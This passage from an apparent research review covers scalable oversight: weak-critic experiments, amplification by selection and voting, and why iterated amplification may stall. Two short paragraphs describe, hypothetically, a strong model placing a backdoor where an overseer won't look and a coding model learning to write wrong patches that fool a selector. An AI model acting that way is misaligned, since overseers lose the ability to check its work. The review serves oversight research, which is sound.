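Later work starts from the scaling laws but has not settled these doubts. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes the laws as empirical observations that still lack a theory of how to allocate oversight. Evidence from real use would help, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

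### When the stronger model wants the right answer

Weak models can be useful to strong ones that cooperate. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic didn't need to know the solution to point out that a condition was missing or that the reasoning seemed incomplete.

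On science and instruction-following, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Strong model alone, one attempt | With weak critic, one attempt | Strong model alone, any of 16 attempts | With weak critic, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
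| Following precise instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The critic in the mathematics test solved only 40 per cent of the problems by itself, yet it seemed to help a model that solved 72 per cent. But the improvement on one attempt is only two problems out of 60. The last two columns count a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers is right, so somebody would still have to find the right one.

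Some of the benefit may come from the chance to revise. When the researchers reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, the strong model still reached 88.0 per cent over 16 attempts at following instructions, well above its score without revision. On science questions, it reached 83.3 per cent, slightly below its score without revision. Having the strong model revise without a critique would have been a useful comparison.

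Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to give the improved answers without seeing the critiques, which is close to a round of amplification and distillation. In the science experiment, average accuracy rose from 38.2 per cent to a peak of 42.7 per cent, but fell to 39.3 per cent after the final epoch. The training used only critiques that led to a correct revised answer, and checking this required an answer key, which an overseer would not have for a task beyond human scale.

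The other way to get more from weak models is to combine their attempts. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, gave GPT-5.4 nano eight attempts at each of 500 software problems. A single attempt succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time. At least one of the eight attempts was correct on 79.0 per cent of problems, and a selection procedure picked a correct one on 76.4 per cent. The procedure used model calls to reject doubtful patches and then compare the rest in pairs, without access to the hidden tests that determined the score.

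The comparisons don't have to be very accurate. If each one prefers the right candidate with probability ½ + σ, and the errors are independent, a majority of r comparisons picks the wrong one with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). At 60 per cent accuracy, 231 comparisons bring the probability of error below 1 per cent. More information about the task also helps. When the judge compared a fixed set of patches written by another model, letting it look through the code repository raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of solved problems from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent.

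This experiment amplified a weak model but did not use it to supervise a strong one. It is still relevant to the ladder, because a team of weak copies has to match or exceed the next model before the team can supervise it. The method can't select a correct solution if no attempt produced one. For 89 per cent of the problems it still missed, none of the eight attempts produced a correct patch, and another eight attempts raised the best possible score only from 79.0 to 79.2 per cent.

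### Why cooperation changes the effect of the gap

A strong model's extra knowledge makes the critic's job easier when the model is trying to get the right answer. A comment as brief as "Check the boundary case" can be enough, because the model can do the check and ignore the comment if it is wrong. If the model is instead trying to hide a backdoor, the same knowledge helps it choose a place where the overseer won't look.

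Replacing the adversary in the coding game with an equally capable sincere model would remove the deliberate backdoors, but the program could still contain accidental bugs. The cooperative experiments still fail in ordinary ways: critics give misleading advice, the comparison doesn't distinguish good work from bad, or every attempt fails. These failures can occur even when the models have equal abilities, so a smaller gap between overseer and model doesn't necessarily prevent them.

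Optimisation pressure can make a cooperative case more adversarial. Suppose the selector prefers the correct patch 60 per cent of the time, and developers reward the coding model whenever the selector prefers its patch. The coding model may learn to write wrong patches that look better to the selector. If the selector then prefers the wrong patch more often than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong choice more likely. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that a comparator whose preferences didn't match correctness could give worse results than skipping selection.

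### When amplification no longer adds anything

Iterated amplification can also fail because a step adds too little capability. If H with several copies of X does no better than one copy, distilling that combined system into a new model brings no useful improvement.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine published studies that compared teams of language-model agents with single agents. On average, the teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a single agent with one attempt, and 4.2 points below a single agent with several attempts or a similar computing budget. In one study, discussion among five agents raised average accuracy from 67.0 to 71.5 per cent, but a majority vote on their answers before the discussion would have reached 74.7 per cent. Many of the teams discussed a shared question instead of dividing it up, so these results are only indirect evidence about decomposition.

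The audit includes a simple model of why discussion eventually stops helping. In each round, an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability f, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability b. If a fraction p of agents start out right, the change in one round is

(1 − p)f − pb.

Discussion raises accuracy only while p, the accuracy beforehand, is below f/(f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers that agents correct and b is the share of right answers they abandon. If agents correct 30 per cent of wrong answers and abandon 10 per cent of right ones, discussion helps only below 75 per cent accuracy. Suppose X starts at 50 per cent and distillation perfectly copies each improvement. X rises to 60 per cent, then 66, then 69.6. Each gain is 0.6 times the previous one, and accuracy never passes 75 per cent unless f or b changes. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) reaches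 a similar conclusion about a single model that learns to revise its own answers. As the model learns to include the improvements in its first attempt, the additional gain from revising disappears.

Better handling of long inputs removes another reason to split. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that teams became competitive mainly when deliberately corrupted material made it hard for a single agent to tell relevant information from misleading information. Anchan and Sen give a formula for when splitting becomes worthwhile. In their illustrative ledger, splitting the work into single transactions is worthwhile from 22 transactions onwards. That threshold would rise to 42 if the model's error rate rose half as fast with the length of the ledger, and to 202 if it rose a tenth as fast.

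Splitting a task helps weaker models more in some settings, but a model can also be too weak to benefit. *SCOPE* (2026) searched for ways to break written policies into simple yes-or-no questions. Weaker models ended up with more questions, while strong models that could already apply the whole policy had less room to improve. On a financial task, the expert's decomposition raised GPT-5's score by nearly 40 points but GPT-4o's by only half a point, from 22.1 to 22.6. GPT-4o presumably made too many mistakes on the pieces, while GPT-5 could do them but struggled with the whole task.

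Even when accuracy rises, X may only be getting more consistent at things it could already do. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained models on their own outputs in a small programming language, where an interpreter could check every answer. Training helped when the models had few attempts per problem, but with enough attempts, the original model solved more problems than the trained one in every training run. Distilling the results of voting or selection could have the same limit. Decomposition is supposed to extend a model's abilities further than voting or selection does.

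*Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) gives some reason to think training can make models better at solving problems by splitting them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model to split a problem, solve the parts and then return to the original question. On competition-level problems, it outperformed a comparably trained model that reasoned straight through by 8.6 per cent on a single attempt and by 6.3 per cent when one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough. Current models may therefore gain little from splitting partly because their training doesn't prepare them for it. But the model in this experiment could see the whole problem throughout, so the result doesn't show that people could check the pieces separately.

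If amplification stops adding anything, models can still become more capable through larger training runs or reinforcement learning. The amplification scheme then no longer determines the gap between overseer and model. A model that learns by imitating Amplify(X) usually ends up close to its overseer in ability, but a new training run can produce a much larger jump. Developers would then need models of intermediate ability to bridge the gap in smaller steps, and each would have to be trustworthy before it could help supervise the next.
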